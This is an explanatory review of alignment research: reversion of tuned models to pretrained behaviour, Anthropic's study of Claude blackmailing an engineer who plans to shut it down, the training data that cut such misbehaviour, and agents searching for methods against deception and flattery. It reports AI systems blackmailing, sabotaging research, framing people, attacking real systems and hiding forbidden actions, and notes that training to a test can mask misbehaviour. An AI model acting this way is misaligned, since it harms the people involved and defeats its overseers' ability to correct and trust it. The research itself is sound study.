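To test whether tuned models return towards their pretrained behaviour, Ji and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more safe or positive examples started with higher scores for safety or positivity, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. After the initial drop, scores fell more slowly, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the models nearing their pretrained state. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the initial drop was steeper in the larger ones.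 It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

The more interesting result is that a model which starts higher ends lower, because having further to fall explains a larger drop but not a lower end point. However, the second round of tuning taught the opposite behaviour directly, so a model tuned on 2,000 unsafe examples may have learned something new from them instead of returning to what it did before. Tuning on neutral data would have been a cleaner test. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory from whole datasets to individual training examples. The original experiments all used small models that are now old.

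### Which training carries over to new situations

Anthropic met a similar problem in its own products. In one test, Claude learns from a fictional company's emails that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some part of post-training had rewarded this behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a lack of relevant safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the test gave the model tools and a goal. The model therefore acted as its pretraining text suggests an AI would in such a story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

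They then tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime:

| Training data | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
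| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting nearly the same temptation helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also explained its reasons worked far better. So did conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, even though these involved no tools and no threat to the AI.

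The quality of the answers in the advice data mattered at least as much as their subject. In the last step of preparing that data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

The advice data also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, whereas training on similar scenarios mainly improved the test score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Training on scenarios like those in a test can therefore hide misbehavior that remains in other situations.

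Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents before any chat training. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI characters, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models learned facts better from documents than from chats containing the same information. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit persisted through RL, but that RL rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The result therefore doesn't show whether the documents' effect would survive training that encouraged the opposite behaviour.

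Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can also change what models learn from later training. Models trained on documents about different specifications of how an AI should behave could end up with different values even after identical alignment tuning. The same examples of good behaviour are compatible with several characters, and the earlier documents influence which one the model learns from them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adaptation alone makes the character. It doesn't show that ordinary web text already contained the character, because the documents that made the difference were introduced in midtraining.

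Despite these successes, alignment training is still unreliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that it often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team and helped to write *The Persona Selection Model*, also reported that Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. If post-training reliably selected one well-behaved character, that character's good behaviour should carry over to new situations much more often.

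Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a more hopeful result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, where they had AI agents search for post-training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audited conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed those that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. But the agents worked on one failure at a time, and every failure already had public benchmarks to optimise against, whereas a good character must also hold in situations for which nobody has written a test.
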